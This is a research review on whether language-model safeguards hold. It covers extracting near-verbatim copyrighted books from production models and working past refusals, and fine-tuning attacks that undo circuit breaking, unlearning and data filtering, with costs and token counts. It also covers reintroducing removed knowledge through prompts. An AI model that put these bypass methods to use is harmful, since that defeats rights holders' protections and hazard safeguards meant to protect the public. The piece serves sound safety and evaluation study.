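AI companies have described their models and safeguards in reassuring terms. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models hold no copies of their training material. In a 2025 report, the Office wrote that one factor in deciding fair use may count less heavily against AI training where effective safeguards stop a model from outputting protected material.

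Ahmed and colleagues tested such limits in their study of four production models. They gave each model an instruction and a short piece of text from the start of a book, and supplied no more of the book after that. To avoid counting coincidences, they counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words. These were their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
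|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These costs exclude the small expense of finding a first prompt that worked. The book has about 77,000 words, so a thousand recovered words cost roughly $1.60 from Claude and 4 cents from Gemini. Few people would pay $120 for Claude's imperfect copy of a novel that shops sell for far less. Gemini's copy cost only $2.44, so the price does little to protect the publisher, although about a quarter of the text was missing.

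Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are in the public domain in the United States. The models produced much less of other books for similar money. A run on *A Game of Thrones* with Claude cost $124.49, and the longest passage it recovered was 1,091 words. Grok produced 1.3% of the same long novel, or about 3,700 words, for $42.36. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance, or of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The July 2025 novel was the study's negative control, and the result supports the view that the recovered text came from memory.

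GPT-4.1's low score probably reflects its refusals more than its memory. For every book, it stopped by the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they tried more intensively, starting from each chapter. A request that the model declined at one time could also succeed at another. The safeguards varied between OpenAI's products too. In an early trial, the ChatGPT website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could not reliably get through OpenAI's programming interface.

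When a model did not reproduce a book's wording, it often wrote new text with the same characters and events. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage long enough to count as copying, but it retold the opening scene. A filter that looks for copied wording would let such text through.

The figures can't be used to rank the four models, because each comes from a single run and the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could. They told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results show that models from four leading companies had memorised long passages of books and that the safeguards of the time did not reliably stop the models from outputting them. All four models are now old, so the results do not show how well current safeguards perform.

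### What fine-tuning brought back

Liu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could bypass the safeguards in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned each model to turn a detailed plot summary into a passage of prose. They gave each fine-tuned model summaries of passages from other books and generated 100 outputs per summary. The test covered 81 books by 47 authors. The fine-tuning data came from the same author's other works for 30 books, and only from Haruki Murakami's novels for the other 51.

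Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the summaries but used its own words. Its longest run of text matching any of the 81 books was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it produced a run of 467 words from *The Hunger Games*. DeepSeek reached 452 words from *A Game of Thrones*, and Gemini reached 445 from *Sapiens*. None of these books was in the fine-tuning data, so the text must have come from earlier training.

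The choice of author for fine-tuning made little difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in tests on five of the books, the models reproduced about as much text. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels also gave comparable results in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore could not prevent such copying by checking whether customers upload copyrighted text.

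They also fine-tuned the models on the same number of synthetic stories, written by a language model. This table gives the longest exact match with *The Handmaid's Tale* in a single output:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After synthetic stories | After Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 words | 18 words | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 64 words | 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | not given | 90 words | 244 words |

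The study calls this extraction near zero, which is fair for GPT-4o if one looks only at long passages. But as Cooper points out, the other two models still produced long matches, both well above the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

The study's main comparison also uses GPT-4o before fine-tuning as the baseline for all three fine-tuned models, so it does not show how much Gemini or DeepSeek would have produced anyway. Gemini might have produced quite a lot, since Ahmed and colleagues got three-quarters of a *Harry Potter* book from it without any fine-tuning. The clearest evidence that fine-tuning released text a model had been withholding therefore comes from GPT-4o.

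### The dispute over short matches

The study's headline figure of up to 85–90% of a book is based on counting five-word matches. In September 2026, Cooper criticised such matches as too short and too easy to piece together from the summaries.

The measure makes this worse by counting a word of the book as covered if any output for any passage matches it, and the outputs for each book total about 100 times its length. A five-word phrase that appears in one output and six times in the book counts as covered in all six places. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was 20% to 51%, although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce.

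The study removes any five-word run that also appears in the summary. Cooper uses an invented example to show why this is not enough. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh, a model can easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The sentence may match the book even though the summary never contained five of those words in a row. For GPT-4o, the released code also prompted the model to use every sentence of the summary in order, which makes such matches more likely.

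Cooper also disputes that the output could replace a book. The covered words are scattered among invented text, and both putting them in order and writing the summaries require a copy of the original. The paper gave no costs when Cooper reviewed it, so Cooper estimated them at $11,500 or more for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book.

A revised version of the paper adds two checks. The first estimates how high coverage would be by chance. Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for books by the same author as the fine-tuning data and 48.5% for books by other authors. This is evidence that chance cannot explain most of the coverage.

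The 11.1% is also higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though GPT-4o had the right summaries and the chance test used the wrong ones. Fine-tuning on novels seems to make a model use more of the stock phrases that novels share. As Cooper suspected, part of the increase after fine-tuning is therefore unrelated to memorising the book in question.

The chance test cannot measure leakage from summaries, because models are never given a summary of the book they are scored against. In the second check, which is meant to address this, Liu and colleagues measured how much the summary had in common with the original passage and the length of the model's longest match for 73,170 combinations of passage and model. The two were almost unrelated, with all correlations between −0.09 and 0.09.

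This check can't settle the dispute because it uses the longest match for each passage, while the objection concerns the many short ones. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the names in a passage, so even a typical summary gives a model plenty of material. A low correlation shows that richer summaries did not produce longer matches, but it doesn't show how many of the five-word matches came from the summaries.

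A direct test would run the whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained, using summaries of those novels. Neither of the new checks does this, so for now the coverage figures are best read as a mixture of memorisation, stock phrases and borrowed words, in unknown proportions.

### What the long passages establish

Long matches avoid nearly all of these problems, as Cooper accepts, because no model could rebuild hundreds of exact words from a summary. The study lists the longest run in a single output for each book and model, so readers can ignore coverage and count only these runs.

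For 70 of the 81 books, at least one fine-tuned model reproduced at least 37 consecutive words exactly, and for at least 50 books the longest run was 100 words or more. The study counts a contraction such as "don't" as two words, so the true lengths are slightly shorter. The main finding, that fine-tuning on one author's books can make a model reproduce long passages by many other authors, therefore holds under a much stricter standard.

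For the other 11 books, no model matched as many as 37 words in a row, yet coverage scores ranged from 20% to 51%. GPT-4o scored 43% on *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance novel, without matching more than 17 words in a row. These scores are poor evidence that the models had memorised the books at all.

The results do not support the claim about how much of each book the models reproduced. DeepSeek's coverage of *A Game of Thrones* was 72%. It produced 1,510 separate runs of more than 20 words from that novel, which must total at least 31,000 words, or about 11% of the text. The model could have memorised well over 11%, but these results cannot show how much more.

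Among matches of more than 20 words, 40% of GPT-4o's, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarised, so the summary could hardly have supplied the words. Summaries of 23 different passages in *Midnight's Children* all led to text from the same passage. Liu and colleagues found that the unexpected passages tended to resemble the requested ones in meaning, and they suggest that models link memorised passages by theme. If so, a customer who fine-tunes a model to write in an author's style could unknowingly publish that author's sentences.

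The long passages also give some idea of where the models got the books. Liu and colleagues searched for the 50 longest matches from each book in two public collections of web text, each with trillions of words. They could not find 61% of the matches, and they found that 80 of the 81 books are in well-known pirated collections. They take this as strong circumstantial evidence that some models trained on pirated copies. But when they ignored capital letters and punctuation, the share they could not find fell to 26%. Much of the text is evidently also on ordinary websites, so a developer who left out the pirated collections would probably still train on long extracts from popular novels.

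Llama 3.1 405B provides the most direct evidence of what post-training does, because Meta published the model both before and after that stage. Liu and colleagues found that the version without post-training reached 92% coverage of a book, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The version Meta trained as an assistant reached only 10.5% to 24.5%. Fine-tuning that version raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

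These percentages have the same weakness as the others, but a 2,680-word passage leaves no doubt that the first version had memorised the text. The assistant's lowest score is about what the chance test gave for unrelated books. Someone who tested only the assistant with these prompts could easily have concluded that it had never learned the book.

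## How much fine-tuning restores removed knowledge

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced hundreds of consecutive words from novels that it had previously only paraphrased. Researchers have run similar attacks on models whose developers tried to remove a whole subject. In one study, filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. In another, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and text and measured different things.

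### Two yardsticks

Some studies fine-tune a model for a fixed amount and then test how many questions it answers correctly. Accuracy is close to what a developer cares about, but the result depends on how long the fine-tuning runs. A model that scores near chance after 1,000 steps might score well after 5,000.

Other studies fine-tune a model until it predicts text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model of the same design, and count the tokens this takes. The count measures how much training an attack needs, not just whether it succeeds. It also works for small models that do little better than chance on exams. But a model can get better at predicting text without regaining the removed knowledge, for example by learning how medical papers are usually worded.

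### Filtering and circuit breaking under the same attack

O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 training steps. Two of the four attacks updated all the weights, and the other two used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, roughly 0.2% of the 15,600 or so chip-hours that pretraining one of the models had taken.

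For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to withhold unwanted answers even when its activations are altered to elicit them. Before any fine-tuning, these models and the filtered ones withheld the biology about equally well. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

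O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores over the course of the attack but do not state the final scores. They call the filtered models "resistant", although the models still learned something during the attack. In a related experiment, they tried to slow this learning by mixing documents full of false biology into the last phase of pretraining. The models learned slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test, but the false documents often raised scores on other tests, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biological vocabulary.

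The attack processed about 160,000 examples, counting repeats. The largest earlier attacks that O'Brien and colleagues list processed up to 64,000 in fewer but bigger steps, so the increase in size is smaller than the step counts suggest. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this attack, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack would probably get more out of them. A better attack might therefore need fewer steps to restore the knowledge.

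Another kind of tampering worked against the filtered models by altering their activations instead of their weights. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions with the options hidden, and O'Brien and colleagues again suspect that test-taking tricks explain the higher scores. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack, but improved its resistance to fine-tuning slightly at most.

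### Harmless fine-tuning

In another test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though this training was not meant to restore the biology knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models also serve as a control. They did not improve after training on WikiText, so the circuit-broken models could not have learned the answers from it either. The knowledge that returned must have been in their weights already. This recovery is better evidence of hidden knowledge than one after training on biology papers, which could have supplied some of the answers.

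People can also restore removed knowledge by accident. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and someone adapting a model to write legal summaries could restore its knowledge of pathogens without noticing.

Filtering seems to be this durable only for facts. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group by fine-tuning them on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. One of the models had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, but it was only slightly more resistant than the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that describing a laboratory method requires precise information found in only a few documents, whereas being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge.

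### Unlearning methods designed to resist fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues also measured accuracy, in the relearning test described earlier. The best of their new methods held up far better than RMU on the cybersecurity questions, and the full results show where that improvement came from:

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – |
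| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU, less variable directions | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking, less variable directions | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, less variable directions | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking turns the outputs of a model's neuron layers away from their original direction, much as circuit breaking does. Most of the gain came from CIR, an earlier technique that removes the most variable directions from each weight update. Without CIR, the new step of aiming the loss at the less variable directions of the activations helped only a little.

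A longer attack might still undo the best method. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula in which changes in the less variable directions also wear off, though more slowly. But they also argue that an attacker could not reliably reverse such changes even with unlimited training. Testing after one fixed amount of fine-tuning cannot show which claim is right.

### Counting tokens

Three studies counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, as did Glarou and Jaggi, and both pairs fine-tuned on papers from PubMed, a large public database of biomedical research. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned on equal parts biology and other articles, counting only the biology tokens. The table converts Rathi and Radford's published ratios to multiples of the figure for document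 filtering.

| Study and model size | Method | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Multiple of document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | RMU | – | 0.7 |
| | Document filtering | – | 1 |
| | Token filtering, loss masking | – | 2 |
| | Token filtering, removal | – | 8.7 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | RMU | 13 million | 0.15 |
| | Document filtering, biology only | 85 million | 1 |
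| | Document filtering, related subjects too | 92 million | 1.1 |
| | Gradient masking | 92 million | 1.1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| | Token filtering, removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| | DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU added little protection in all three studies. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, RMU at first raised the loss on medical text to 10.73, about three times the loss of the model trained with token removal. Most of that increase disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps. A model's loss before an attack is therefore a poor predictor of how long its protection will last.

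Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it matters when a model is trained against medical documents. DETER does this throughout pretraining by raising the loss on those documents. Restoring the removed knowledge in their 521-million-parameter model took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone, but only 1.06 times as much when they trained against the same documents after pretraining instead.

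### Why the counts disagree

RMU looks better than filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's results because they applied it to a model that was already filtered, so their figure of 0.15 million tokens includes the protection from filtering. The other two studies used RMU instead of filtering, and it looks worse in their results.

RMU also made very little difference. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens. The filtered model caught up after about two and a half steps on average, and adding RMU delayed this by roughly one step. DETER's 2.09 million tokens amount to about 51 steps.

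Results differ most for document filtering, which took 85 million tokens to undo in one study and 0.10 million in another. The choice of text probably explains much of this difference. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered model was trained on little text in the style of research papers. The filtered model's loss started only 0.21 per token higher, and it could make up some of that gap by learning how papers are worded. In the Wikipedia study, both models had already learned the style of the test articles, so the filtered model had to learn more about the subject itself to catch up.

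The Wikipedia data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, which supports this explanation. Undoing the stricter filter took 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of the biology that the unfiltered model had learned from. RMU had left much of the earlier learning in place, and undoing it took 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of that biology.

Shilov and colleagues also used larger steps, each with about 260,000 tokens of biology. Training with larger steps usually takes more tokens in total, because the model updates its weights less often. The two studies differ by a factor of about 850 in tokens but about 130 in steps.

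The model trained with gradient masking was slightly worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model might learn anything more slowly. To control for this, they repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when these were equally weak. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model's loss converged with that of the model filtered for biology alone. The difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is also only 25 steps. Masking therefore seems about as durable as filtering, with no clear advantage.

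The attacker's settings also affect how much fine-tuning is needed. Glarou and Jaggi compared two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Their smallest filtered model took 0.27 million tokens to catch up with AdamW for both pretraining and the attack, and 0.13 million with Muon. They searched for the best learning rate for each model and found that the next higher and lower rates were slower or failed. A developer who tests a safeguard with one untuned attack can easily overestimate its strength.

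The optimizer may also help explain why token removal beat document filtering by a factor of 8.7 in one study and 2.2 in the other. Rathi and Radford used AdamW, a larger model and a document filter that let more medical text through. Nobody has varied the optimizer, model size and filter one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Whether protection grows with model size

In absolute terms, DETER became harder to undo as models grew. Undoing it took 0.39 million fine-tuning tokens at 113 million parameters and 2.09 million at about one billion. For document filtering, the number fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million.

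However, Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained their larger models on more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With DETER, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to restore the knowledge was about 0.017% of the pretraining tokens for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. The attack needed more tokens on larger models, but the number of pretraining tokens grew faster. For document filtering, the share fell more than tenfold. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning under every method, with the steepest decline for RMU.

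All of these counts come from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with each increase in model size, which is encouraging, but this trend does not show how much fine-tuning a model a hundred times larger would withstand.

### Matching the loss without regaining the knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi also checked whether a model that had caught up on medical papers could answer medical questions. They stopped each attack when the model first matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, then measured its loss on the correct answers to questions from four medical tests. The figures below are for their 521-million-parameter models and show how far each was behind the unfiltered model:

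| Method | PubMed tokens (millions) | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Extra loss after matching on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| DETER | 1.58 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

Measured by loss, all four models had recovered. Yet the filtered model was slightly worse at medical questions than before the attack. On average, it assigned each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did, and DETER assigned about a tenth. Learning to predict the papers had evidently not restored most of the missing medical knowledge.

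Fine-tuning on papers also made the models worse at general questions, probably because short answers are so different from research articles, and this decline explains part of the remaining gap on medical questions. The filtered model's extra loss on general questions rose only from 0.06 to 0.15, while DETER's rose from 0.28 to 0.71, so more of DETER's apparent protection could come from a general decline in performance.

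The results for RMU are easier to interpret. About four steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all the extra loss that RMU had added on medical answers, and the remaining loss was about what filtering alone would have produced.

Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models well past the matching point, to 16 million tokens for the largest. DETER stayed worse at medical questions than document filtering throughout, but by the end it was level with token filtering. Measured by loss, DETER had withstood nine times as many tokens as token filtering. A developer choosing between DETER and token filtering would reach different conclusions depending on the measure, and medical questions are closer to the real concern than the wording of papers.

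This also reduces the apparent conflict with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Undoing a filter with 0.10 million tokens means that the filtered model can become as good at predicting papers as another model that had rarely seen any, not that it can learn a dangerous subject from a few dozen papers.

### Whether data is the attacker's main cost

A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop anyone from restoring removed knowledge. The 51 steps that undid DETER would take a single modern chip less than a minute at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured when pretraining their own models. Their 305-million-token attack used 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. They point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand.

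They argue that good training data may be the harder thing to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that collecting data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Data on real weapons would be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless papers.

An attacker would probably spend less than the $200,000. That figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker does not need, and covers other subjects besides biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, and the medical studies drew their attack data from a free, openly licensed collection. Much of the expense comes from deciding which documents matter, and a language model can now do some of that work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution.

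The argument is stronger for knowledge that isn't in published papers. Someone who wants a model to help with an unpublished laboratory procedure has to find a description of it and needs enough expertise to judge whether the description is good. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

The cost of fine-tuning data protects a model only if the model lacks the knowledge. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which is free and harmless, was enough to undo circuit breaking. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the unlearned models recovered answers that were not in the fine-tuning data. An attacker doesn't need documents that state the knowledge if the model still stores it. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the missing facts, or at least enough related material for the model to work them out.

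### Why differential privacy needs no such count

Differential privacy limits the extraction of any single record, and an attacker cannot raise that limit by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data, whatever the optimizer, learning rate or length of training. There is therefore no number of fine-tuning tokens at which the limit fails. The same is true of filtering's guarantee for the documents it removes.

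Neither guarantee limits what an attacker can teach the model with new biology papers. The token counts for filtered models therefore measure how quickly a model learns a subject, which depends on its general ability and on the attacker's data and skill. For circuit breaking and RMU, the counts mostly measure how quickly training can undo a change that left the knowledge in the weights. In both cases, a better attack can lower the count after the developer publishes the model.

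## When the knowledge is supplied in the prompt or worked out by the model

A person who types a phone number into a prompt already has the number, so a model that repeats it reveals nothing. But the harm from hazardous abilities comes from what someone can do with the model's help, and the necessary facts can come from the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. So a model with no hazardous facts in its weights might still help someone who gives it the right papers.

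Filtering's formal guarantee covers only how the removed documents could have influenced the weights, so pasting a document into the prompt doesn't break it.

### Questions with and without the source

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous information that the models had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be answerable by experts without the paper, but hard for other people without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered all 1,000 questions both "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

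The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Filtering had removed facts, but the model could still read a biology abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap on the open-book test may exist because the best answers combine the abstract with background knowledge.

Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject, kept filtered models from answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

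No model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies what the filter removed. Such an attack might not need hazardous training data, since fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model.

The open-book test was easier than real research because the prompt always contained the right abstract and nothing misleading. The forget set has about 150 million tokens, so a million-token prompt could hold less than 1% of it, and a person or a search tool would first have to find the relevant part.

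For other purposes, developers want a model to use what is in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats the loss of this ability as a defect of unlearning. In one example, the prompt supplied facts about an author called Hina Ameen that the models had unlearned. A model unlearned with NPO answered that she grew up in Tokyo instead of Karachi, and one unlearned with RMU produced gibberish. With a modified version of either method, the model answered correctly from the prompt. This would help someone who wants a company to remove their details from a model's weights but still wants the model's help with their CV. For hazardous biology, the same modification would remove the only kind of protection that worked in the open-book test.

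### Whether the person needs the model

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool probably gives people little extra help, because they could use the search tool themselves. This should be true of the open-book questions, which were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. It is less obvious for a task that requires finding fifty papers, noticing where they disagree and turning them into a plan.

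In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had several leading models from mid-2025. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The "4.16 times" in the study's summary is a ratio of odds, and the increase in accuracy was somewhat smaller.

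On one set of tasks, participants received the most important paper at the start. The group with models scored 0.534 and the group without them scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models did not help because participants already had the paper, which is what the reply predicts. The evidence is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help. On the other seven sets, where participants had to find their own sources, the group with models did better every time.

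The reply therefore seems more convincing when someone already has the right source than when they still have to find it. The study cannot show how much a filtered model would have helped, because these models could also use facts stored in their weights.

The reply also depends on a person doing most of the work. In the same study, models working alone often beat the people they were supposed to assist. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out many steps in a row. It can search, read, run programs and revise its plan even if its user doesn't understand the subject. The relevant measure is then how much more the agent can do than its user could do alone with the same papers.

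Physical work is still an obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the group with models had completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

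Both studies used models that are well over a year old, so they probably understate how much current models can help. The contrast between the studies still suggests that models help more with finding and interpreting information than with laboratory technique.

### Putting back what unlearning removed

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect unlearning cannot stop a model from using a concept, because a user can define it again in the prompt. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. If a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, a user can still describe a big, striped cat under another name, and the model can reason about it. The developer could prevent this by also removing the concept of stripes, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

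A better unlearning method would not solve this problem, because even an oracle model, which never trained on anything about tigers, could use the description. Shumailov and colleagues argue this without an experiment, but the later open-book results support their argument, because filtered models are close to oracles.

The problem is less serious when the user has to supply more of the knowledge. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but a laboratory method may take many pages and include details that nobody has written down. Someone who can supply all of it has little need for the model. The argument is strongest when the missing piece is small and the rest is general knowledge that the developer wants the model to keep.

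Sometimes the model can work out a missing fact from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training document did. Such inferences were unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures. More capable models may well be better at this, which would make it harder to remove a fact by deleting only the documents that state it.

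Glukhov and colleagues argue that a person can also do the reasoning, by working out a forbidden answer from several answers that are each harmless enough for a model to give. A safeguard that judges each answer separately may therefore allow all of them. Unlearning the forbidden answer does not prevent this either, because the permitted answers are ordinary science that the developer meant to keep.

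Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that detect attempts to reintroduce forbidden knowledge. They expect such filters to be imperfect because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. A refusal may also show a malicious user which of several ideas is worth pursuing.

### Why filtering worked for facts but not for toxicity

Filtering greatly reduced what models knew about hazardous biology, but similar attempts to make models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests have had mixed results. Two earlier studies found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts, even after safety training. The researchers suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that a prompt containing several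 examples of the unwanted behaviour could still elicit it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the explanation applies to propensities, not knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. Unlike a scientific fact, it does not depend on a few documents, so a model can learn it from text that no filter would remove. For example, any useful assistant learns to comply with requests, and complying with a harmful one is much the same behaviour.

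The distinction is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies of toxicity and biology used different models, filters and attacks, so one of these differences could also explain the results. A better test would filter out a body of facts and a type of behaviour from otherwise identical training sets, then try to restore each with the same amount of effort.

Many of the abilities that concern developers come from combining pieces of knowledge, rather than from an isolated fact or a propensity. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call these capabilities and distinguish them from knowledge, such as a particular fact. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, requires knowledge of programming, some logic and the patience to try many ideas. All of these are useful for harmless work, but together they can produce a harmful ability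 that no training document describes.

### A result that was not in the training data

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or file is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK in real products. The Hacker News (2026) reported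 that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that someone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one after several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, using mathematical software and published papers, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

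The best previously known attack was far weaker, so Claude could not have copied this one from a published paper. It got the components from its training data and the papers it looked up, but it had to work out the attack itself.

This also weakens the argument that people could read the sources themselves. Specialists had access to the same papers for two years and had not published this attack, while a model working with someone outside the field found it in less than three days of running time.

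This suggests that filtering would do little to remove an ability like this, though Anthropic did not test a filtered model. A filter that removed every document about attacks on HAWK would not have removed this attack, since none of them contained it. A broader filter could remove all lattice mathematics, but a model that is good at algebra and programming might still learn enough from papers it looks up. Removing algebra and programming as well would make the model useless for most technical work.

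This inference is uncertain because Claude may have relied heavily on cryptography it learned in training, and a model trained without any might not understand the papers well enough to build on them. The open-book test does not settle this, because its questions required little more than finding an answer in an abstract. Someone could check by training a capable model without cryptography, then giving it the literature and the same problem, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

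The second reason is that a computer can check an attack on HAWK. Claude could run its attack and see whether it recovered the key, so it could try many ideas and discard the bad ones. A biological method usually needs a laboratory test, which takes longer and requires skills that the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues mostly lacked. The HAWK result is therefore better evidence about cryptography and software than about biological weapons.

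Rathi and Radford think filtering would still be useful even if a very capable model can learn a filtered subject from search results. The model would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, so a program that monitors its reasoning would have more chances to detect a dangerous request, but only while a company runs that program.

### A separate source of knowledge for vetted users

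A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get informed answers, but the model would lack the information when responding to untrusted users.

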